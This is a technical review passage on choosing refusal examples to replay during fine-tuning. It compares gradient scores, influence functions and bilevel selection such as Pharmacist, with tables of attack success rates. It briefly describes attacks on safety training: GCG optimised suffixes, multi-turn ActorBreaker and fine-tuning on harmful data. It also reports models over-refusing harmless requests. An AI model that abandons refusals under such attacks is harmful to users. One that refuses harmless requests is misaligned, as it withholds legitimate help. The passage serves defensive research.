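| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Maximally interfered retrieval | 5.02 | 2.66 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Often forgotten before | 4.65 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Forecast to be forgotten | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

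Every method replayed the same number of examples. Replaying the forecast examples removed most of the forgetting that random replay left in three of the four columns, and about half of it in the other. This worked almost as well as replaying the examples that were actually forgotten. Finding those examples would be too slow in practice because it means testing every earlier example after each correction.

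Maximally interfered retrieval barely improved on random replay here. Jin and Ren suspect this is because a correction damages just 1% to 10% of examples, and the method checks only a random subset of the memory. A subset of 50 might contain only one or two damaged examples. Missing damaged examples would be less of a problem for a safety pool of a few thousand refusals, since a developer could check all of them once before training.

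More surprisingly, the simple count of past forgetting did much better than random replay on FLAN-T5, even though it ignores the correction at hand. Some examples may be easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. If refusals are like this, a developer could find the easily forgotten ones once and replay them with every new task, without calculating how much each one conflicts with that task. The count also improved Jin and Ren's forecasts on new kinds of tasks. Their F1 score (a balance between missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect) was about 50 with the count and about 35 without it.

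They also tested a version of the first-order calculation that uses only the last hidden states. It worked well when they trained only the output layer, with F1 scores of about 70 on BART0 and 68 on FLAN-T5 Large. When they trained all the weights, the scores fell to 43 and 13. The last-layer calculation that favours refusals similar to the task may also work less well when all the weights are trained.

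The main results may overstate the benefit of replaying the most damaged examples, because the model was tested on the same examples that were available for replay. Replaying a forgotten example repairs that example directly, even if it doesn't help with any others. Jin and Ren found the same trends on separate examples from the earlier tasks, so the benefit seems to extend at least to other examples of those tasks. Refusal has to generalize further, to harmful requests that may look very different from anything in the replay pool.

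### Choosing refusals that conflict with the task

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to safety examples in a method called DualSelect. Before each epoch, it scores every example in a pool of harmful prompts with safe answers:

$$a_j=\ell_j-\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g_j,g_T)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the current loss on safety example *j*, and the constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set how much conflict affects the score. An example scores high when the model fits it badly and a task step would make the fit worse. The method averages the gradients of the top-scoring 10% of the pool and adds $\rho$ times this average to every task update in the epoch. This is close to ordinary replay, except that the safety gradient stays fixed until the next epoch.

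The strength $\rho$ must be large enough to offset the damage. In the two-weight example, if A were the only chosen example, $\rho$ would need to be at least 0.5, the value at which the combined step leaves the loss on A unchanged. If C were the only chosen example, $\rho$ would need to be at least 1/3.

On Llama 3 8B, the safety examples chosen this way did better than random ones, but it isn't clear that conflict with the task was the reason. The score also favors examples with high loss, and replaying weak refusals may help whether or not they conflict with the task. Examples that agreed with the task also beat random ones, although the first-order rule would predict that they need replay least. Comparing high-loss examples that conflict with the task to high-loss examples that don't would help separate the two explanations.

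The task data also differed from what an honest developer would use. The main dataset mixed ordinary instructions with red-teaming conversations that may contain unsafe answers, and DualSelect filtered these data too, keeping about 90% of the answer text in each batch. Its main result, a safety score at least 5.10 points above the best competing method, therefore comes from the whole system, including this filtering. The score is a win rate, which measures how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from a model with standard fine-tuning, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

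### Turning the score on the task data

The dot product between a task example and a safety example can also show which task examples to filter out.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the first-order formula in this way and found that a small part of a harmless dataset can damage safety far more than a random part of the same size. Ranking examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers was not enough, because the lowest-ranked examples also did a lot of damage. Subtracting their similarity to the gradients of refusals of the same requests improved the ranking.

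Even then, the score was better at finding harmful data than safe data. Llama-2-7b-Chat had an attack success rate of 3.8% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random ones. With Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples led to a higher attack success rate than random ones, 17.5% compared with 8.2%, though both figures varied a great deal between runs.

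Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied the idea at a much larger scale. They took Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest lowered the success rate of GCG attacks by up to 22% relative to ordinary training, with little loss of ability. GCG is an automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. Their method also worked better than having a language model judge the examples, and better than the earlier method by He and colleagues. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which contain nothing a content filter would flag.

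They reduced the computation by calculating gradients for only the last four blocks of the model and compressing them heavily. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, scoring the 2,483 safety examples by Bianchi and colleagues would take about ten seconds, so Jin and Ren's objection to the computation required for gradient products is much weaker for a pool of this size.

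Accuracy is a bigger concern. On maths data, Reddy and colleagues used the compressed gradients to predict which problems a model would newly solve after training. The score ranked a newly solved problem above another problem 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough for removing a fifth of a huge dataset, where many mistakes average out, but it is less reassuring for choosing 50 refusals.

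### Filtering by the size of the gradient

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler filter that uses no safety examples and ignores the gradient's direction. The first-order formula gives some reason to expect this to work, since a task example with a small gradient can't do much damage in one step, whatever the gradient's direction.

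They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 Dolly examples, taking either the fifth with the largest gradients, the fifth closest to the median, or a random fifth. The attack success rates on AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the grader, were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

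The moderate examples did roughly half as much harm as random ones, or less if one counts only the rise from the starting level. A longer experiment trained three models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. These rates are averages over the four stages:

| Model | All the data | Random fifth | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
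| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The smallest gradients were the safest, but they gave task performance 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than moderate ones. For Llama with moderate gradients, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, nearly as large as the average, although Bach and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the training stages. The advantage over random selection remained when they changed the order of the tasks on Llama, with rates of 1.0% against 7.8% in one order and 0.8% against 15.5% in another.

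The filter removes mostly short answers. Answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the small-gradient group. Many came from classification and closed questions, where the dataset's answer is a word or two but a chat model would normally write a paragraph. A large gradient may therefore mainly indicate that an answer's format differs from what the model would normally write, which fits other evidence that training on an unusual format can weaken refusal. A developer might get much of the benefit without computing gradients, by leaving out very short answers, but Bach and colleagues did not test this.

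They also tested gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update without removing any data. It lowered Qwen 2.5's average rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Clipping shrinks a batch's combined gradient but, unlike filtering, doesn't change its direction, so examples with large gradients still dominate it. Their method adds about 50% to the training time, and they didn't compare it with replaying safety examples.

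### A limit on unwanted change

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, also select task data, but they do compare their method with replay. The developer supplies a small set of examples of the target task and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep its present behaviour. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the average shift in the model's output probabilities on the reference prompts is about

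$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, is large in directions where a small weight change alters the model's answers a lot. The method looks for the step that improves the target task most while keeping this drift within a budget. When the limits on drift and step size both bind, that step points along

$$-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g_T$$

with $\alpha$ depending on the budget and *I* the identity matrix. It then picks the training examples whose gradients together come closest to producing this step.

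In the two-weight example, suppose the reference prompts are sensitive only to the first weight, so that *F* is 4 for that weight and 0 for the other, and let $\alpha$ be 1. The task gradient (2, 1) then becomes (0.4, 1). A step of the original length in this new direction raises the loss on A by 0.04 instead of 0.5. But it raises the loss on C by 0.62 instead of 0.3, because the reference prompts are not sensitive to the second weight, which the step now changes more. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete reference set can lead to an underestimate of the true drift.

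The sign of the dot product also distinguishes damage (negative) from improvement (positive), while the drift budget penalizes any change. With refusals as the reference, it would penalize changes that make the model safer as well as those that make it less safe.

None of the experiments used refusals, however. The reference sets covered stereotypes, bias, truthfulness, maths and general knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and compared their method with random selection and with LESS, which picks the training examples whose gradients best match those of the target task. LESS is thus a version of the "most helpful" rule. Changes relative to the model before fine-tuning were:

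| Training data and measure | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: problems solved at first try, in points | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| Code: stereotype score (closer to 0 is better) | +0.54 | +1.00 | +0.15 |
| Medicine: exam accuracy, in points | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medicine: truthfulness score | −0.069 | −0.062 | −0.038 |
| Instructions: prompts followed, in points | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
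| Instructions: general knowledge, in points | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

SAFE-DRIFT preserved truthfulness better in the medical experiment, but its accuracy gain was less than half that of random selection. Its advantage on stereotypes was well within the variation between runs. LESS did worse than random selection on all three target tasks in the table, although it is designed to find the most helpful examples for those tasks. It did slightly better than random selection on a fourth task, emotional support conversations. A good gradient match at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that an example will be useful.

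In the code experiment, Jung and colleagues also added reference examples to the data chosen by the other methods, at 10% or 20% of the training set. SAFE-DRIFT improved coding more than any of these versions and changed the model's outputs on the reference prompts least, without training on the reference set. The drift measure may understate the benefit of replay because it counts any departure from the original model's probabilities, and training on reference examples can cause such a departure even when the answers get better. Repeating the experiment with harmful requests as the reference set, refusals as the replayed examples and attack success as the measure would show whether careful filtering can replace replay.

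## Influence estimates that trace refusal back to single training examples

A gradient product predicts the effect of one training step, but developers care about the finished model. An influence function estimates how that model would differ if one training example had been weighted slightly more or less, or left out. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. In principle, it could rank every refusal in a candidate pool without a separate training run for each.

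### The formula and its correction for curvature

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss on all *N* training examples, and give one example *z* a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training should now end at the weights $\theta(\epsilon)$ that minimise $J$ plus $\epsilon$ times the loss on *z*. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,g_z=0$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on *z*. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ shows that the weights move at the rate $-H^{-1}g_z$. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. If $g_v$ is the gradient for a held-out harmful request and its refusal, *v*, the influence of *z* on *v* is

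$$I(z,v)=g_v^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

A positive score means that more weight on *z* should make the refusal more likely. Removing *z* altogether corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$.

Without $H^{-1}$, the score is the plain gradient product. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, the other training examples counteract most of the change that one example makes to the weights, so $H^{-1}$ shrinks the contribution of those directions to the score.

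In the earlier two-weight example, candidate A had gradient (−3, 1), candidate C had (0, −3) and the held-out refusal had (−1, −2). The dot products with the refusal's gradient are 1 for A and 6 for C. Suppose the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. Dividing each weight's term in the dot product by its curvature gives influence scores of 2.8 for A and 0.6 for C, so A becomes the better choice.

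The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but a short fine-tuning run may not reach one. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers usually add a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. Too much damping cancels the correction. In the example, adding 100 to both curvatures puts C ahead again, by almost five to one.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, EK-FAC replaces about 280 trillion entries with two matrices of the same size as the weights, plus one correction factor per weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports influence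 estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, dropped the Hessian and followed the model through several stages of training instead. Their score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{E}\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla\ell(v;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after epoch *i*, $\eta_i$ for the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\Gamma$ for the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make for *z*. The saved models come from a warm-up, four epochs of LoRA training on a random 5% of the data. A random projection then compresses each gradient from 135 million numbers to 8,192. Strictly speaking, this isn't an influence function, because it adds up the effects of single steps and does not estimate the result of retraining.

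LESS selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training on these examples beat training on a random 5% in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. None of the tests concerned safety, and LESS performed worse in the later experiments by Jung and colleagues.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found much worse results when they tested a safety problem in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. The table shows how often a harmful training example ranked first under each score. LiSSA and DataInf both approximate the influence function.

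| Harmful share of training data | Plain gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row a random guess would be right 8% of the time, so none of the gradient scores beat chance. The test was easier for similarity than it seems, because the test requests and the harmful training examples came from the same collection, AdvBench. Similarity's top 20 also included only about half of the 20 harmful examples.

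Li and colleagues partly blame damping. They argue that the Hessian has few directions with much curvature, so after damping its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the score is little more than a gradient product. LiSSA closely matches the plain product, which supports this argument. But the argument isn't conclusive, because the gradients of training examples may lie mostly in the few directions with much curvature.

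They also point out that fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights no further than fine-tuning on harmless data, yet the attack success rate was 90.95% after the harmful data and 0.48% after the harmless data. This is weaker evidence against influence functions, which depend on the direction of the movement as well as its size.

### Repeating influential examples and rewriting them

Even a good ranking is useful only if acting on it changes the model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in OLMo 2 7B. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 instruction data raised the probability of refusals to 300 held-out harmful requests. They then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, the 1,600 lowest-scoring and a random 1,600.

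For each set of examples, they retrained from the base model after doubling the examples' weight, removing them, replacing their answers with refusals, or replacing their answers with statements of compliance such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." The refusals came from 100 templates. The figures below are safety scores averaged with equal weight over five sets of harmful requests, where higher is safer. With the original data, the average was 80.5%.

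| Change to the 1,600 examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Removal | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Answers replaced with refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Answers replaced with compliance | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to help most left the model slightly less safe, and removing them did less damage than removing random ones. These differences are small enough to be noise, but neither shows the predicted effect. Replacing the answers in those examples with refusals raised the score by 4.4 points, while doing the same to random examples did not raise it. The gain was from 79.2% to 88.0% on harmful requests from WildJailbreak but only from 84.1% to 85.9% on HarmBench.

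Compliance had a far larger effect than refusal. Changing 2.5% of the answers caused a 25-point drop, even when the examples were random. This fits the replay experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which unfiltered BeaverTails answers did damage, and is another reason to check the answers in a pool before ranking them.

The safety gain probably came with substantial over-refusal. Replacing the high-influence answers with refusals lowered the XSTest score, where higher is better, from 51.6% to 25.2%, while doing the same with random examples lowered it only to 50.4%. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as over-refusal. However, replacing the same high-influence answers with compliance also lowered the score to 25.2%, so it can't measure only refusals of harmless requests.

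A second test, the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, is also hard to interpret. The paper treats a higher score as better, but the score rose from 64.4% to 76.4% with high-influence refusals and fell to 28.8% with high-influence compliance. A refusal rate would move in the same directions. If the score is a refusal rate, the model with high-influence refusals refused 12 percentage points more of these harmless requests.

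The paper's main experiments test a related behaviour, declining questions that have no reliable answer, in four models. There too, doubling or removing influential examples had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting worked consistently and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. On OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the low-influence examples raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 46.9% to 63.3%, compared with 50.2% for random examples.

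EK-FAC also picked better examples to rewrite than the plain gradient product did, at least on OLMo 2 1B, which is evidence that the Hessian correction can matter in language models. But ranking examples by the absolute value of the score worked well too, so the score may be better for finding requests related to a behaviour than for predicting whether a given answer helps or hurts.

### What this means for a replay set

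An example can therefore show where further training would have a large effect, even if repeating the example unchanged does little. One likely reason is that the model has already learned most of what the original answer can teach, so training on it again produces only a small gradient. A new answer gives the model something different to learn. DataRx applies a similar idea by favouring refusals that differ most from the model's own answer.

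This suggests that developers could use influence estimates to find important requests in the pool and then examine their answers. If an important request has an evasive or partly compliant answer, rewriting the answer may help more than replaying the example twice. Rewriting influential task examples as refusals would be a mistake, since the model would learn to refuse the task.

Replaying influential refusals may still help. Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of some examples in the Tulu data, which already contain curated safety examples. Replay usually adds refusals to task data that have none, where the first copy could matter much more than a second. Luo and colleagues also started from a base model, so their experiment shows how a model learns to refuse, not how refusal survives later fine-tuning.

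The random comparison was also rather weak for this purpose. Random Tulu examples include maths and coding questions, and training a model to refuse to solve an equation teaches it little about harm. Rewriting 1,600 random harmful requests would show whether influence estimates do more than find the right topic.

### Tracing safety loss back to the data

The filter that Reddy and colleagues applied to Tulu 3 relies on a simplified version of LoRIF, an influence method that stores each gradient in compressed form. They dropped its curvature correction, and their score adds up, over the chosen layers,

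$$(u_z\cdot u_t)(v_z\cdot v_t)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two short vectors whose outer product approximates a layer's compressed gradient, *z* is a training example and *t* is an unsafe answer. Each layer needs only 64 stored numbers. The researchers justify dropping the correction by saying that they need only a ranking, but the two-weight example shows that curvature can change a ranking as well. The better justification is that the simple score is cheap and worked.

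The unsafe answers were 43,469 responses from a public collection, SafeRLHF, and a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, supplied the gradients. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of Tulu 3 before training gave these attack success rates under GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to each request:

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' score | Reddy and colleagues' score |
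|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The gains over using all the data were smaller on ActorBreaker, at 3.0 to 6.7 points. This attack approaches a harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns. Over-refusal on OR-Bench changed little, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

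Removing more data didn't keep helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG rate fell to 30.3% with a fifth of the data removed but was 39.0% with two fifths removed, about the same as with no filtering. Part of the reason may be that filtering by this score also removes safety examples. Removing a fifth of the whole dataset took out about 40% of the examples from two safety collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, including a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. Refusals and unsafe answers on the same topic can evidently have similar gradients, so a low score doesn't indicate a good replay example.

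Rosser and Lee (2026) had less success with filtering in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They removed the examples that seemed responsible for various behaviors of OLMo models, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, but most of the behaviors hardly changed. A behavior that thousands of examples support may persist without the most influential few. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, removed almost 188,000 examples, but they tested only one set of unsafe answers and no specific harms. It is therefore unclear how far their result extends.

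### Scores that go out of date

A developer who chooses a replay set before fine-tuning has only the starting model to work with, and its gradients may be a poor guide to the gradients later in training.

LESS gives the clearest evidence that skipping the warm-up makes influence estimates less useful. Data selected with gradients from Llama 2 7B before any warm-up gave an average test score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for data selected after the usual warm-up. Gradients from the chat version of the model also gave 46.2, so earlier instruction training on other data did not replace the warm-up. The versions without warm-up had to use a simpler formula that ignores Adam, but that formula did nearly as well as the full one when Xia and colleagues applied it after a warm-up. They conclude that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning and much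 less later on.

Reddy and colleagues saw a similar change in a study of models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by the similarity of their gradients to those of the harmful answers. With a fine-tuned Mistral model, an insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen, it was 60.4% after fine-tuning and 55.2% before.

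Yet their filter for Tulu 3 worked even though its gradients came from a small model that hadn't trained on the filtered data. They suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct, so it depends more on the model's state. Refusals in a replay pool are linked fairly directly to refusals of other harmful requests, so early scores may be more useful than the code experiment implies.

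A short warm-up on the task data, mixed with some random refusals, would be a sensible precaution. Another is to reselect the safety examples during training, as Chen and colleagues do before each epoch. In their experiments on Llama 3 8B, safety examples chosen once for conflict with the task gave a safety score of 84.48%, compared with 80.83% for examples chosen once at random. Their full method, which reselects examples and also favours those with high loss, did better.

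That is the closest test of scored safety examples against random ones, but its scores are gradient conflicts and losses, not influence functions. No published study seems to build a replay set from influence scores and compare it with a random set of equal size. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle with a pool of only a few thousand refusals.

Such a study would have to deal with duplicates. Influence functions score each example separately, so taking the top 100 could fill the replay set with variations on a few requests, which would rarely happen with random selection.

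## Bilevel optimisation for learning which safety examples to keep

Bilevel optimisation can deal with duplicates because it evaluates a whole set of examples by the model trained on it. It has two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, except that each example has a weight. The outer problem is to find the weights that make the trained model do best on separate data, such as refusals kept out of training.

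Several groups have used bilevel optimisation to select data for making language models safer, but none of them chose a replay set. *Pharmacist* (Liu and colleagues) selects examples for a model's original safety training. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks task data by how well it fits with a fixed set of safe examples, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts SEAL to medical task data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a bilevel formulation to pick a single example for repairing a fine-tuned model.

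### Why the full problem costs so much

The idea does have a history in replay. Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, used it to decide which images a classifier should keep from earlier tasks. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i* and $w_i$ its weight, the problem is

$$\min_{w\ge 0,\ \lVert w\rVert_0\le m}\ \sum_i \ell_i(\theta^*(w))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(w)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

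where $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of examples with a weight above zero. A good solution is a set of at most *m* examples that trains a model almost as well as the complete data would.

The bilevel method builds the set one example at a time. It scores the candidates with the same inverse-Hessian formula as an influence function, adds the one with the highest score, then readjusts the weights of the chosen examples and computes new scores. The readjustment lowers the scores of duplicates. In a pool of refusals, for example, once the set contained a refusal to explain lock-picking, a near copy would add little, so its score would drop. In a demonstration with five kinds of object, the method included the rare peppers, which random sampling missed.

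Bilevel optimisation is NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Methods that follow the gradient of the outer loss usually find a decent solution, but they must re-solve the inner problem after every change to the example weights. For ResNet-18, a small image network, estimating one outer gradient took a minute. Borsos and colleagues therefore chose their examples with a simpler stand-in model, which made each step 200 times faster but was still slow for sets of more than 500 examples. A language model with 7 billion parameters is hundreds of times larger than ResNet-18, so the methods for language models simplify the problem much further.

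### How Pharmacist learns its weights

Pharmacist's purpose is to find safety data whose effect survives when a customer later fine-tunes the model on a mixture that includes harmful examples. Unlike TaskVary, the rule that picks the safety data least similar to the task, it doesn't need to know the customer's task. Each candidate *i* gets an adjustable number $w_i$, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

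$$\gamma_i(w)=\frac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j)}$$

Let $g_i$ be the loss on candidate *i*, *h* the loss on a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and *f* the loss on the same requests with safe answers. Both sets have 200 examples, and neither is part of the candidate pool. The problem is

$$\min_w\ f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta)$$

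The subtracted term is a simulated attack, a single training step of size $\alpha$ that makes harmful answers more likely. The outer loss therefore measures how well the model still gives safe answers after the attack.

Before selection starts, the base model trains on the whole pool for 200 steps, which produces the weights $\theta_0$. (LoRA sets one of its two matrices to zero at the start, and the other would then have no gradient.) The algorithm then repeats these steps:

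1. Reset the model to $\theta_0$.
2. Take one weighted training step on a batch of ten candidates, $\theta'=\theta_0-\eta\sum_i\gamma_i\nabla g_i(\theta_0)$. This stands in for the whole inner problem.
3. Take the harmful step from there, $\theta''=\theta'-\alpha\nabla h(\theta')$.
4. Compute the gradient of the held-out safety loss at that point, $v=\nabla f(\theta'')$.
5. Use *v* to adjust the numbers $w_i$ of the ten candidates.

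After 20 passes through the pool, the candidates with the highest numbers become the chosen set.

The last step follows from the chain rule. Raising $w_k$ increases the weight of candidate *k* and reduces the others, so it moves $\theta'$ at the rate $-\eta\,\gamma_k(\nabla g_k-\bar g)$, where $\bar g=\sum_i\gamma_i\nabla g_i$ is the weighted average gradient. The harmful step multiplies this by $I-\alpha\nabla^2h(\theta')$, which contains the Hessian of the harmful loss. Liu and colleagues treat this second-order term as a constant, a shortcut from earlier work on meta-learning, and only the factor $1-\alpha$ remains. With learning rate $\eta_w$ for the selector, the update written out is

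$$w_k\leftarrow w_k+\eta_w\,\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\gamma_k\; v\cdot\big(\nabla g_k(\theta_0)-\bar g\big)$$

A candidate gains weight when its gradient aligns with the held-out safety gradient more closely than the weighted average does.

In the earlier two-weight example, suppose *v*, the gradient of the held-out refusal, is (−1, −2). The dot products with *v* are 1 for A, −5 for B and 6 for C. With equal weights the average is 2/3, so A gains a little weight, C gains a lot and B loses some. As C's weight grows, the weighted average rises above 1 and A starts to lose weight too. If *v* stays the same, nearly all the weight ends up on C.

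This update is much closer to a plain gradient score than you might expect from the nested formulation. Because the model returns to $\theta_0$ every time, the candidates' gradients never change, and *v* can change only as much as two small steps allow. A copy of C would score as high as C, so the shortcut loses most of the protection against duplicates. The simulated attack affects the update only by shifting the point at which the algorithm computes *v*.

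### Results with half of the safety data

Liu and colleagues tested Pharmacist in the same maths experiments as TaskVary, again keeping 5,000 of the 11,604 BeaverTails examples or 2,500 of the 5,018 from RepNoise-Refusal. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B, depending on the harmful share of the task data:

| Harmful share | BeaverTails, chosen | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, all | RepNoise-Refusal, chosen | RepNoise-Refusal, random | RepNoise-Refusal, all |
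|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.70 | 59.70 | 57.50 | 2.20 | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| 5% | 60.40 | 64.20 | 60.50 | 15.10 | 17.40 | 14.10 |
| 10% | 61.30 | 65.10 | 62.50 | 21.40 | 26.50 | 19.10 |
| 20% | 64.90 | 67.90 | 64.80 | 37.30 | 43.70 | 40.10 |
| 30% | 65.60 | 68.70 | 65.10 | 53.40 | 56.60 | 54.00 |
| Average | 61.58 | 65.12 | 62.08 | 25.88 | 29.52 | 25.92 |

The chosen examples beat random ones in every row, by about 3.6 points on average, and did about as well as the whole pool. That looks better than the results for spreading refusals across harm categories, where one chosen refusal was as effective as about 1.3 random ones. But the whole BeaverTails pool was only 3 points better than 5,000 random examples, so matching it required only a small improvement over random selection.

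Changing the pool had a far larger effect than choosing within it, as the first row of the table shows.

Part of Pharmacist's gain may come from removing the compliant answers in BeaverTails, since the gradients of those answers should point away from those of the held-out safe answers. A comparison with 5,000 random refusals would show how much of the gain comes from this. Removing compliant answers probably doesn't explain all of it, because the gain was just as large on RepNoise-Refusal, which seems to consist mainly of proper refusals.

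The researchers also tried other models, tasks and forms of safety training, always with BeaverTails and 10% harmful task data:

| Setting | Chosen | Random | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, news classification | 61.7% | 65.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment classification | 60.9% | 66.6% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 61.0% | 63.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 57.6% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
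| Llama 2 7B with RepNoise, maths | 64.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B with Booster, maths | 63.4% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 7B with Vaccine, maths | 53.8% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 7B with T-Vaccine, maths | 51.3% | 52.4% | 54.6% |

The last four rows use defences meant to make safety training harder to undo. Vaccine and T-Vaccine disturb the model's activations during safety training, RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of harmful content, and Booster simulates harmful training steps and penalises their effect.

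The chosen examples again beat random ones every time, but the whole pool beat the chosen examples in six of the eight rows, including those for Booster and Vaccine. The paper's abstract highlights the other two defences, where the chosen examples beat the whole pool by 2.6 points with RepNoise and 3.3 with T-Vaccine. With T-Vaccine, however, 5,000 random examples also beat the whole pool, by 2.2 points.

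The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points, not counting variation from training. The advantage over random selection is consistent, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but many of the comparisons may use the same random set, which could have been a poor one.

Tests of the method's settings give more reason for caution. They used Llama 2 7B, the maths task and 10% harmful data, where random selection scored 65.1%:

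| Size of harmful step, $\alpha$ | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 65.6% |
| 0.1 (the main setting) | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% |
| 1 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 66.3% |

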